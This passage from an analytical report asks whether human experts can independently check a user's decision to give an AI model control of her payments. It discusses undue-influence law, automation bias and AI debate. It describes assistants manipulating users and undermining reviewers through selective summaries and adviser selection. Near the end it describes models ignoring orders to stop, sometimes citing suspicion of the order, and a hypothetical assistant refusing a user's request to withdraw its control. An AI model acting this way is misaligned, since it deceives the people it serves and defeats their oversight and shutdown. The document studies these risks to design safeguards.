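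The second fact limits the first. Without it, a court would have to suspect every birthday present to a parent and every fee paid to a doctor. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), where a woman had given away almost all her property, Lord Justice Lindley asked whether the gift was too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls later added that the worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

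In Tate v Williamson, another nineteenth-century case, an Oxford undergraduate sold his estate to his financial adviser for half its value and then drank himself to death at twenty-four. His executors asked the court to cancel the sale, and it did. Lord Chelmsford remarked that judges had always taken care not to fix the exact limits of their power to cancel such sales. That helps to explain how courts have managed without the kind of definition that Byrnes despaired of finding. An adviser can't escape scrutiny by using a tactic the courts haven't listed, because he has to account for the transaction whatever tactics he used.

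The person complaining also doesn't have to prove that she would have refused if nobody had influenced her. The English Court of Appeal once required this, but a 2002 decision dropped the requirement, and undue influence now only has to be one of the causes. A judge can therefore avoid much of the guesswork about what Ruth would have wanted without the influence. But the law also covers some decisions that aren't tainted in the sense used here, because the person might have made them anyway.

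Judges have differed over advisers who meant no harm. Lord Nicholls said that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety", so a husband who talks up his business prospects as any reasonable husband might is not guilty of it. But in Pesticcio v Huet (2004), Lord Justice Mummery said that a court can step in even if it doesn't find that anyone acted dishonestly or wrongly. It is enough that the presumed influence worked to the victim's disadvantage and that ordinary motives don't explain the transaction. Ruth's assistant was honest and wasn't trying to get her money, but a court that followed Lord Justice Mummery could still find undue influence where one that followed Lord Nicholls could find none.

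These legal protections would come late for Ruth, if at all, because a transaction made under undue influence stands until somebody challenges it. The victim can also lose the right to challenge it by waiting too long after the influence ends. Tate's executors sued after he died. Ruth is content, so she would have no reason to sue.

California Courts contrast these lawsuits with conservatorship hearings, in which a judge decides whether someone else should manage an adult's affairs. A lawsuit is usually about a single transaction in the more distant past. In a conservatorship case, the influence may have occurred in the last few months and be about to occur again, and court investigators increasingly go out and interview the person concerned, which is closer to what Ruth needs.

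### When a bank has to act

Lending against a family home is a closer parallel, because the check comes before the transaction. Etridge combined eight appeals. In seven, a bank wanted to enforce a mortgage that a wife had signed to secure the debts of her husband or his company, and she argued that he had obtained her signature through undue influence. In the eighth, a wife sued the solicitor who had advised her. The banks had not influenced the wives and would ordinarily have known nothing about what happened between husband and wife.

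The House of Lords held that a bank must take protective steps whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The Court of Appeal had required the bank to know more, for example that the couple lived together or that the wife trusted her husband with money. Lord Nicholls reasoned that a bank can't measure how much one person trusts another and shouldn't try, so the test has to be simple. For the same reason, he extended it to every guarantee where the guarantor and debtor have a non-commercial relationship. He drew on an earlier case in which a junior employee had given an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft and a charge over her flat.

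Judges have since made the test stricter. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) concerned a woman who was emotionally vulnerable when she met a Mr Bishop. She owned her home outright and had substantial savings, and he persuaded her to exchange both for a property he was building, which he remortgaged in 2013 for £384,000. The bank believed the couple would use the loan mainly to buy a second property to let and to repay an existing mortgage, but the bank also required him to pay off £39,500 of his own car and credit card debts.

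The trial judge found that she had acted under his undue influence, but three courts in turn held that the bank had not needed to take any steps, because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a bank must act if more than a trivial part of a couple's loan pays off the debts of only one of them. In this case, about a tenth of the loan did. Lady Simler reasoned that guaranteeing somebody else's debt is no less dangerous when a joint loan comes with it, and that lenders need a test they can apply by looking at the proposed transaction, rather than estimating the danger case by case.

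A similar test would suit Ruth's request. Anyone can see from her message that the request would end human approval of her payments, and nobody would have to estimate how much she trusts the assistant. The assistant also would not decide when a check was necessary, whereas it does in the procedure that Xu and colleagues propose.

### What the solicitor is there to do

A bank in this position can explain the risks to the wife itself at a private meeting, but in practice banks prefer not to, partly because customers later claim that a manager made them promises there. They rely on a solicitor instead, and Lord Nicholls set out the steps they should follow. The bank must write to the wife directly, tell her that it wants a solicitor's written confirmation so that she can't dispute the mortgage later, and ask her to choose the solicitor. It must then send the solicitor details of the husband's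 debts and the new loan. If it suspects that he has misled her or that she isn't acting freely, it must tell the solicitor why.

The solicitor has to see the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. At a minimum, he should cover the following:

- What the documents mean and what could happen to her, including the loss of her home and bankruptcy.
- How serious the risk is, given the size and purpose of the loan, her own means and any other assets that could repay it. He should warn her that the bank might increase the loan without asking her.
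- That she has a choice, and that the decision is hers alone.
- Whether she wants to go ahead, or would like him to negotiate better terms first, such as a lower limit on what she could owe.

If the bank withholds information he has asked for, he should refuse to give the confirmation.

A solicitor who followed this list would explain to Ruth that payments would leave her account before anyone had looked at them. He would ask what she would live on if some went wrong, and whether she might prefer to keep approving large payments herself, an option the assistant may never have mentioned.

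The solicitor would not certify that the wife was free of influence. The Court of Appeal had said that a solicitor must satisfy himself of this and refuse to act if he can't. Lord Nicholls thought that this went much too far as a general rule. He said that the questions would outrage many wives, that the couple would bear the cost, and that solicitors usually lack the information to answer them and aren't equipped to do so "in any really worthwhile way". The bank's steps, he said, are meant to reduce the risk that a husband wrongs his wife, not to discover whether he has. Lord Bingham said that if everyone follows the steps, the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the facts should all but disappear, but the risk that he has coerced her only falls to a level that makes it proper to lend.

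The steps explain the transaction, which corrects misunderstanding but does much less about pressure or dependence. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone else's influence. Adkinson, in *Under the influence?*, a short guide for lawyers, quotes Lord Hobhouse on the same point: "It is their weakness which is being protected not their inability to comprehend." Ruth could repeat every risk back to the solicitor and still want the handover because she believes she can't manage. If the case reached court, the judge would have to decide from all the evidence whether the advice had freed her from the influence.

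The solicitor also cannot veto the transaction. If he thinks it is a bad one, he must say so and give his reasons, but a wife may do something financially unwise if she wants to. He should refuse to go on acting only when it is "glaringly obvious" that somebody is grievously wronging her. This respects her freedom, but it lets through any case in which the wrong is well hidden.

The solicitor may even act for the husband. Lord Nicholls accepted that a wife might hold back in front of her husband's lawyer, and that the lawyer might put her interests second without realising it. But a separate solicitor costs more, and some wives prefer one they know. He thought the solicitor's duties gave the wife enough assurance, since the solicitor owes them to her alone when advising her, and she can sue if the advice is bad. This falls short of an independent check in the sense used here, but it is more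 than a second AI reviewer could offer Ruth, because an AI owes her no professional duty and she can't sue it.

In Etridge, the wives' lawyers argued that the legal advice was often perfunctory, that everyone knew it, and that the whole arrangement was a charade. The judges did not adopt that description, though Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Mrs Wallace said she had spent at most three or four minutes in the office of a solicitor who turned out to be acting for the bank. If a wife's own solicitor advises her badly and the bank had no reason to know, the bank can normally still enforce the mortgage, and she has to claim against the solicitor. Banks therefore have a much stronger interest in getting the solicitor's confirmation than in the quality of the advice.

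The judgment contains no figures on how often such a meeting uncovers pressure. Lord Nicholls was guessing when he wrote that wronged wives were "presumably a small minority".

### Advice that made no difference

In the New Zealand case of Contractors Bonding v Snee (1991), a mother rejected good legal advice. Mrs Snee's son had bought a travel agency and needed a $50,000 bond to run it. The company that issued such bonds wanted security, so he asked his mother to guarantee the bond with a mortgage on her house. Her lawyer twice advised her against it. Her son collected the documents from his own lawyers and took them to her, and she signed.

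Two years later, customers' money had disappeared and the bond company moved to take the house. Mrs Snee obtained a High Court order to stop it, and there was a finding that alcoholism had significantly impaired her mind. The Court of Appeal agreed that her son had exercised undue influence over her, but it ruled against her. The son had not been acting as the bond company's agent, so the court would not hold his conduct against the company, and the guarantee and the mortgage were both enforceable.

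The lawyer was right and did everything an independent adviser could reasonably do, but Mrs Snee spoke to him only twice, while her relationship with her son was lifelong. Ruth might likewise see a solicitor on Tuesday afternoon and discuss the meeting with the assistant that evening.

An English creditor in the same position today would have to take the Etridge steps, since a mother's guarantee for her son isn't commercial. Those steps might not have saved the house, because if her lawyer had confirmed in a letter that he had explained the risks to her, the creditor could ordinarily have relied on it, whatever the lawyer had advised her to do.

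### Donors and dying patients

Some medical checks try to find out whether anyone has pressured the patient. In the United Kingdom, a prospective living organ donor must first see an independent assessor. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, trains the assessor, who is not on the team treating the donor or the recipient. The assessor interviews the donor and recipient separately and together, then reports whether the donor understands the operation and whether there are signs of pressure or payment. The Authority then decides whether surgeons may operate.

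The assessor's task goes further than the solicitor's. The assessor also hears from the person who stands to gain, and can compare that person's account with the donor's. The assessor's report can also stop the operation, even if the donor firmly consents.

The Authority approves nearly all the cases it sees, but that doesn't show how well assessors detect pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it turns down 5 donors in 1,000. Relatives might have pressed only those 5, or they might have pressed 50, of whom the assessors missed 45. The interview may also have deterred some families from pressing a relative to donate, or hospital staff may have turned pressured donors away earlier, and neither would appear in the Authority's refusals. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know from another source which donors had been under pressure.

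Assisted-dying laws usually involve two doctors. In Oregon and California, one takes charge of the request and the other examines the patient separately, and both must be satisfied that the patient is acting voluntarily. California's End of Life Option Act also requires the first doctor to ask the patient, with nobody else present except an interpreter, whether they feel coerced or unduly influenced "by another person".

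That is the private question from the earlier calculation. It works fairly well for detecting a threat but poorly for detecting influence the patient hasn't noticed. A doctor who followed the wording literally also wouldn't ask about an AI.

The Australian state of Victoria tried to prevent health workers from giving patients the idea of assisted dying. Its law, as passed in 2017, forbade them to raise the subject with a patient in their care, so the patient had to mention it first. But some patients may never learn of a lawful option that they would have wanted to consider. Max Harms's proposal to penalise an AI for changing people's values has a similar drawback, as he admits.

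No one knows how often two doctors miss a patient who has been pressured into asking to die. Oregon's annual reports give one of the few available figures. In recent years, doctors had referred only about one in a hundred of the patients who died under the state's assisted-dying law for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation. This doesn't show how often doctors detect pressure, because the evaluations mainly assess whether a disorder has impaired the patient's judgment, and the figure leaves out everyone who asked to die under the law but didn't.

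Philip Nitschke, the campaigner who designed an assisted-suicide capsule called the Sarco, has proposed that an AI should replace the psychiatrist in testing whether a person has the mental capacity to decide. Capacity means being able to understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. Someone whose family has pressed them for months may have all of these abilities, so even a perfect test of capacity would not show whether the decision was free. This is again Lord Hobhouse's point about comprehension and weakness. A test that relies only on the person's answers would also miss what a doctor with doubts could learn from relatives or from a nurse who knew the patient.

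### When the adviser is an AI

The most useful rule to borrow from the courts is the one that shifts who must explain a decision. Lord Justice Lindley described the classic relationships of influence as those in which one person had a duty to advise another or to manage his property. Ruth's assistant advises her and is seeking to manage her property as well. Someone would have to explain her decision to give up every approval if she proved that she trusted the assistant with her finances and a judge agreed that the decision called for an explanation.

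A judge might not agree, since people set up automatic payments every day for ordinary reasons. Ruth's request would be unusual because it was so broad and because she told the assistant to stop asking her. A good explanation could include proof that she knew she could keep some approvals, or a letter she wrote before the eight months began, saying she wanted the same thing. The assistant's statement that it did nothing wrong would add little.

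English law hasn't settled who "somebody" is when the adviser is an AI system. An AI system is not a legal person, so Ruth can't sue it or make a contract with it. The obvious candidate is the company behind it. If she hands over her accounts by signing up to that company's payment service, the company is the other party to the contract, and a court could treat what the assistant said to her as the company's own dealings with her. The court would still have to decide whether Ruth's trust in the assistant counts as trust in the company, which she may never have thought about.

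Suppose instead that Ruth's bank carries out the payments and another company runs the assistant. The bank's position is then much like that of the bond company in Snee. The bank influenced nobody, and a court would ask whether the assistant was its agent or whether the bank should have been alert to the assistant's influence. The Etridge rule doesn't clearly apply, because it covers people who guarantee somebody else's debts, which Ruth isn't doing.

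The assistant gains nothing for itself, but this matters less than one might expect. A person who proves actual undue influence doesn't have to show that the transaction harmed her, and it seems to make no difference whether the influencer benefited. But gain is often what makes a transaction look odd. The adviser in Tate v Williamson got an estate at half price, which anyone would notice. Ruth's case is harder to notice because she keeps her money, and the company gets perhaps a higher subscription and a more loyal customer.

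Lord Nicholls thought that what passes between husband and wife at home could not be regulated or investigated before the wife signs. Ruth's conversations with the assistant, by contrast, are all recorded, so a reviewer could read what a court in a marriage case has to infer. But a solicitor with an hour to spare can't read two hundred evenings of conversation. Keeping the assistant out of the meeting is also less effective than keeping a husband out, because Ruth may arrive with questions that it helped her write.

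Independent advice is expensive at scale. If a million people a year made requests like Ruth's and each needed an hour with a solicitor at £200, the bill would be £200 million. Ruth might find £200 a fair price for advice about all her savings, but it would be far too much for a request to pay the window cleaner automatically. Lord Nicholls similarly rejected detailed questioning of every wife because he presumed that most had suffered no wrong.

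A single habit in a widely used assistant could affect thousands of decisions at once, whereas an overbearing husband affects one family. Investigators could look for such a habit by comparing many users, but a judge examining one marriage can't make that kind of comparison.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban would not protect Ruth, who lives in England, but it would apply if a company offered the same assistant to a pensioner in Dublin.

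A regulator would have to establish every condition of the ban. The system must use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Their aim or effect must be to materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must have taken a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must have caused, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

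The deceptive assistant chose its remarks about the gas bill to get the accounts, so it plausibly meets the first condition, if anyone could prove what it was doing. The honest assistant is a harder case. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm, and the main text covers techniques that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect. But the technique must be subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and a habit of sympathising with discouraged people may be none of these.

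Under the third condition, a regulator would have to show what the pensioner would have decided without the manipulation. English courts no longer require this of someone who complains of undue influence. The last condition may not be met if the assistant pays every bill correctly, because the pensioner may no longer control her affairs but have suffered no loss that a regulator would call significant.

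The ban's main strength is its penalties, which can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They give a company reason to look for manipulative behavior in a product before releasing it, rather than wait for users to notice. They do not cancel a decision that a user has already made. To undo such a decision, the pensioner in Dublin would have to rely on Irish law, including its rules on undue influence.

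## Can outside human experts check the decision if the AI can influence them too?

The solicitor in the mortgage cases explained a transaction and left the question of influence to a judge. An outside expert, such as a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser, could go further and ask whether anything has tainted Ruth's request. The expert didn't go through the training that made the assistant agreeable, and can ring her neighbour. But the expert has to find out what was said in eight months of conversation, and the assistant is the obvious source.

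### What an interview can establish

An expert can check whether Ruth understands her request by asking her to describe, in her own words, what would happen after a wrong payment. To find out whether she knows the alternatives, the expert can ask why she doesn't want to keep approving payments above £200. If nobody ever mentioned that option, she will probably say so. The expert can check for outside pressure by meeting her privately and asking practical questions, such as who knows her password and what would happen to her flat if she changed her mind. The expert can also compare the request with wishes she expressed before she had the assistant, for example in a letter to her bank or a remark to a friend.

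The assistant didn't influence those earlier wishes, but a letter can't show whether failing eyesight or the assistant's sympathy has changed Ruth's mind since she wrote it. And most people have never written down how they feel about approving their own payments.

An interview can't reveal what Ruth would have wanted without the assistant. Suppose two women make the same request, and both understand the risks, know the alternatives, face no threats and have left no letter. Without the assistant, one would have made the request anyway, while the other would still be approving every payment. Even an excellent interviewer could write the same report on both.

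### What a reader can see in the log

An expert with enough time could look for the assistant's influence in the log. How well people do this seems to depend on what they are looking for. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters coded companion apps' replies to users who were saying goodbye for specific tactics, such as ignoring the goodbye or pressing the user to respond. Their agreement on the six apps ranged from 0.91 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

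*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes a similar exercise in which three AI security researchers labelled single replies from models. Half the replies came from models in which the experimenters had induced a hidden intention. Using a written definition, the three reached a correct majority verdict on 90 percent of replies in the emotional manipulation set, 95 percent in the commercial set and all of them in the political set. Two of the three had also co-written the paper, which may have made the task easier.

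People agree less when they have to say whether a whole dialogue is manipulative. Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.596 among the 17 students who read dialogues for *MentalManip* (2024) and 0.429 among the five who did so for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025).

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations with AI systems for pursuit of a hidden incentive and for manipulation, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores matched in 13 conversations for hidden incentives but in only 6 for manipulation. Despite these disagreements, the human ratings separated the deliberately manipulative assistants from the ordinary ones almost perfectly.

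This is encouraging if Ruth's assistant is deceptive, but less so if it is honest, since an honest assistant has no hidden incentive for a reader to find. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested software for detecting, from the conversation alone, whether a company's assistant is exploiting a weakness that the customer has disclosed. Detectors trained for the task recognised exploitation better than general-purpose AI judges, but were weaker on covert goals and on kinds of vulnerability that were new to them. The paper also notes that exploitation doesn't prove that a company set a goal, because models push options on their own too.

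The people in these studies judged single replies or single dialogues, but a reader of Ruth's log would have to spot a pattern across two hundred evenings.

### How the assistant can affect the expert

An independent check needs someone who did not shape the request, gains nothing from it, and has sources of information other than the assistant. An assistant can undermine such a check without lying, and sometimes without planning to.

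Ruth may ask the assistant to find her a solicitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of experts miss 5 percent of tainted requests and the other half miss 35 percent, for an average of 20 percent. An assistant that recommends whoever has the happiest clients may pick from the lenient half, since clients tend to like advisers who approve what they want. The chance of missing a tainted request then rises from 20 percent to 35 percent. This can happen even if the solicitor is honest, qualified and has no connection to the assistant, because the solicitor was not selected independently of it.

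A solicitor with only an hour will also want a summary of the log. If the assistant writes it, the check no longer relies on independent information. Even if every sentence is true, the summary may leave out that the gas bill came up mainly when Ruth hesitated. The solicitor is less likely to ask about an omission than to question something in the summary.

Ruth's testimony may not be independent of the assistant's summary. On the evening before the appointment, she may ask the assistant what the solicitor will want to know, and it may help her put her reasons clearly. The solicitor then hears from Ruth what he has already read in the summary and takes the match as confirmation, although both accounts come from the assistant. Her account could also affect any AI tool the solicitor uses. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026)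 warns that patients who describe their symptoms so as to favour one explanation may steer a model's reasoning towards that explanation.

The solicitor's software may even run on the same model as Ruth's assistant, in which case the check would not use an independent method. A document-review tool would then probably overlook the same things as a new copy of the assistant, even without any contact between the two systems. The timing of the software's advice also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* studied doctors who received AI suggestions while they were still gathering information and forming hypotheses, and reports a sign of over-reliance. A solicitor who sees suggested questions during the interview may not think of his own.

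The solicitor may also question the assistant directly. Hearing its side seems fair, but it puts his independence at risk because the assistant can then persuade him too. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first produced more statistics in its favour. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. It then used a growing mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

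Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer, in which case the model did nothing obviously wrong by defending its choice. But Ruth's case has no known correct answer either, so a solicitor would also struggle to tell whether the AI was persisting in an error or rightly defending its decision.

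### Why three experts can be little better than one

Suppose that each expert misses 20 percent of tainted requests, and that a request goes ahead only if three experts all approve it. If their errors are independent, all three miss a tainted request with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that they rely on one summary written by the assistant, and that half the time this makes their errors coincide. In that half they behave like a single expert and miss 20 percent, while in the other half they still miss 0.8 percent. Overall, they miss

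0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

or 10.4 percent. Seven more experts with the same summary would bring this down only to about 10 percent, whereas two experts with independent errors would miss just 4 percent.

Experts who work independently can still make the same errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each expert still misses 20 percent of tainted requests on average, but the rate depends on the problem. In five out of six tainted requests, the problem is a threat or a misunderstanding, which each expert misses 8 percent of the time. In the sixth, it is slow influence that the person hasn't noticed, which each expert misses 80 percent of the time. Three experts who have never met or shared a document would then all miss 8.6 percent of tainted requests. Nearly all of these would be cases of slow influence, because interviews are poorly suited to detecting it and adding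 more of them helps little.

| Arrangement | Tainted requests that go ahead |
|---|---|
| One expert | 20% |
| Three experts must approve, independent errors | 0.8% |
| Three experts must approve, errors coincide half the time | 10.4% |
| Three experts must approve, nothing shared, one case in six hard for all | 8.6% |
| One approval is enough, up to five independent tries | 67% |

In the last row, Ruth can take a refused request to new experts until one approves. Five independent experts would all catch a tainted request about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), so at least one would approve it about 67 percent of the time. Shared errors would reduce that figure, since five experts who always agreed would let through only the 20 percent that the first one missed. But the assistant could use each refusal to improve the next summary, and a new expert who never hears about the earlier refusals has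 no reason to suspect this.

Requiring several approvals also blocks some people who have decided freely. If three independent experts each wrongly refuse 5 percent of freely made requests, together they will block about 14 percent of them.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence on experts who get faulty information from an AI, because researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it.

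*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

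Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

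*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Explanations don't consistently help, and they sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An outside expert would find a short summary of two hundred evenings very hard to verify, and a well-written explanation could increase their trust in it even if it were wrong.

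However, doctors don't simply adopt whatever an AI offers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the group with the model had a median score of 76 percent and the group without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model left much of its good advice unused, and a solicitor might similarly ignore an AI's true warning about Ruth.

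*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors whose patients had used it and those of other doctors, and consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot produced. Because the study took place in ordinary clinical practice, its result is useful to weigh against the trials with planted errors. But the comparison covered the notes as a whole, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a chatbot report that was wrong.

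Some evaluators can't see the original material at all. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. They recruited evaluators from universities and a freelancing site to judge answers under time pressure. After the training, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about stories and 18.3 percent on programming tasks.

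Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the stories. When the three researchers corrected one version of the story task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they still find the underlying risk plausible.

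Their criticism weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the situation they describe is similar to the solicitor's. A reward model that never sees the story can reward only what sounds right. Similarly, a solicitor who reads only the assistant's summary can do little more than judge whether it sounds right.

A second source of information can reduce some of the harm from wrong AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light that rated each recommendation, based on the average assessment from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.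 The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light, but the light gave the doctors information on each case that didn't come only from the system advising them.

### Hearing the case against the assistant

Ruth's solicitor could also ask another AI to argue the opposite case. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. One system could point out that nobody suggested an independent adviser, and the other could show him the evenings when the assistant encouraged her.

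*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text in question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without this information gap, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. Ruth's case has such a gap, since the debaters could read the whole log and the solicitor couldn't.

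Carro and colleagues then ran five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The AI debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People who read a debate were correct 41.3 percent of the time beforehand and 57.6 percent afterwards. People who dealt with a single AI consultant, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it, went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The solicitor is in the same position as this second group if he hears only from Ruth's assistant. Debate improved accuracy, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

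A single AI consultant may also make people more confident in their mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgments of claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after hearing from the AI, confidence rose by 20.0 percent with a consultant and 9.9 percent with a debate.

Combining judges' separate answers improved accuracy more than having the judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after them. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. The votes came from a reanalysis of existing answers, so the result deserves some caution, but it fits the calculation about shared errors.

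Debate did not reliably help AI judges, and discussion could make them conform. In panels of seven judges running on one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, correct minority judges abandoned their answer 11.1 percent of the time, and wrong minority judges adopted the correct one 27.8 percent of the time.

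A debater can also gain votes by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias in human judgment in one of four ways: making them longer, relying on information introduced early, using professional-sounding jargon or including logical fallacies. Among 369 participants, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. That side accused the real culprit in only half the debates, so the rewriting did not favour the truth. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable.

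Warnings during the conversation may protect people better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that names manipulative tactics in an AI's messages, highlights the wording and explains which hidden incentive it may serve. The 488 people in their experiment sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. Those who had the interface shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78 percent less than those who didn't. A solicitor questioning Ruth's assistant could use a similar tool from another supplier. But every assistant in the experiment was manipulative, so the result doesn't show how often such warnings would turn people against an honest one.

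### Would a detached expert resist?

A solicitor has some protection that Ruth lacks. He has no friendly history with the assistant, doesn't depend on it for his bills, and sees the case only once. If Ruth's trust grew out of eight months of company, an outsider may quickly notice what she can't, such as how often the gas bill comes up. He may also be warier than the doctors in the trials, because they consulted the AI for help and he would be looking for signs that it had influenced Ruth. But none of the experiments above tested a professional whose job was to find an AI's influence on a client. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't fill this gap, because the experts in them were persuaders, not targets.

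But the doctors did not need to be attached to ChatGPT to follow its errors. They saw each case only once, and they had trained for this. They probably went wrong because they had a plausible answer in front of them and checking it took time. The solicitor will also have a plausible summary, and less opportunity to check it. The effect of one persuasive conversation may fade over months, but that won't help if he signs his letter the same afternoon.

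Because the solicitor meets the case only once, he also never knew Ruth before she had the assistant. He can't tell that she used to enjoy her accounts and be proud of them. He may also deal with the assistant repeatedly through other clients. Dratsch and colleagues established their invented product's credibility with just ten correct ratings. A solicitor who has found two hundred summaries accurate has a much better reason to trust the next one, and will usually be right to. He is then likely to be least careful when a summary is accurate in every sentence but leaves out the pattern that matters.

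A neighbour or a family doctor could tell him how Ruth used to talk about money, which would give him evidence that the assistant did not shape. He would have to choose these witnesses carefully, because Daniel may be the person who has known her longest.

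## What should happen to a request that cannot be verified?

A solicitor who has read the log and talked to the neighbour may still not know whether the assistant shaped Ruth's wish. Refusing every doubtful request would give the assistant a veto over the woman it works for. Suppose Ruth gives up her approvals, then changes her mind in the spring and writes, "Stop paying things. I want to approve them again." Daniel visited her that afternoon. An assistant allowed to refuse doubtful requests could reply that he has probably pressured her, and keep paying.

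The AI might be right about Daniel, but it could give the same reply to anyone who tried to limit it, including a developer who ordered it to shut down.

### When models doubt an order to stop

Current models ignore some orders to stop, and sometimes give suspicion of the order as the reason. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of computer work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its trusted operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of cases on a set of programming problems, 1.4 percent in recorded conversations with software developers, and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was suspicion of the request, given in 38.6 percent of the failures. Most of these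 responses came from one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and few of them used the signature check.

Confirming the sender didn't always help. In the conversations with developers, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmation that the signature was genuine.

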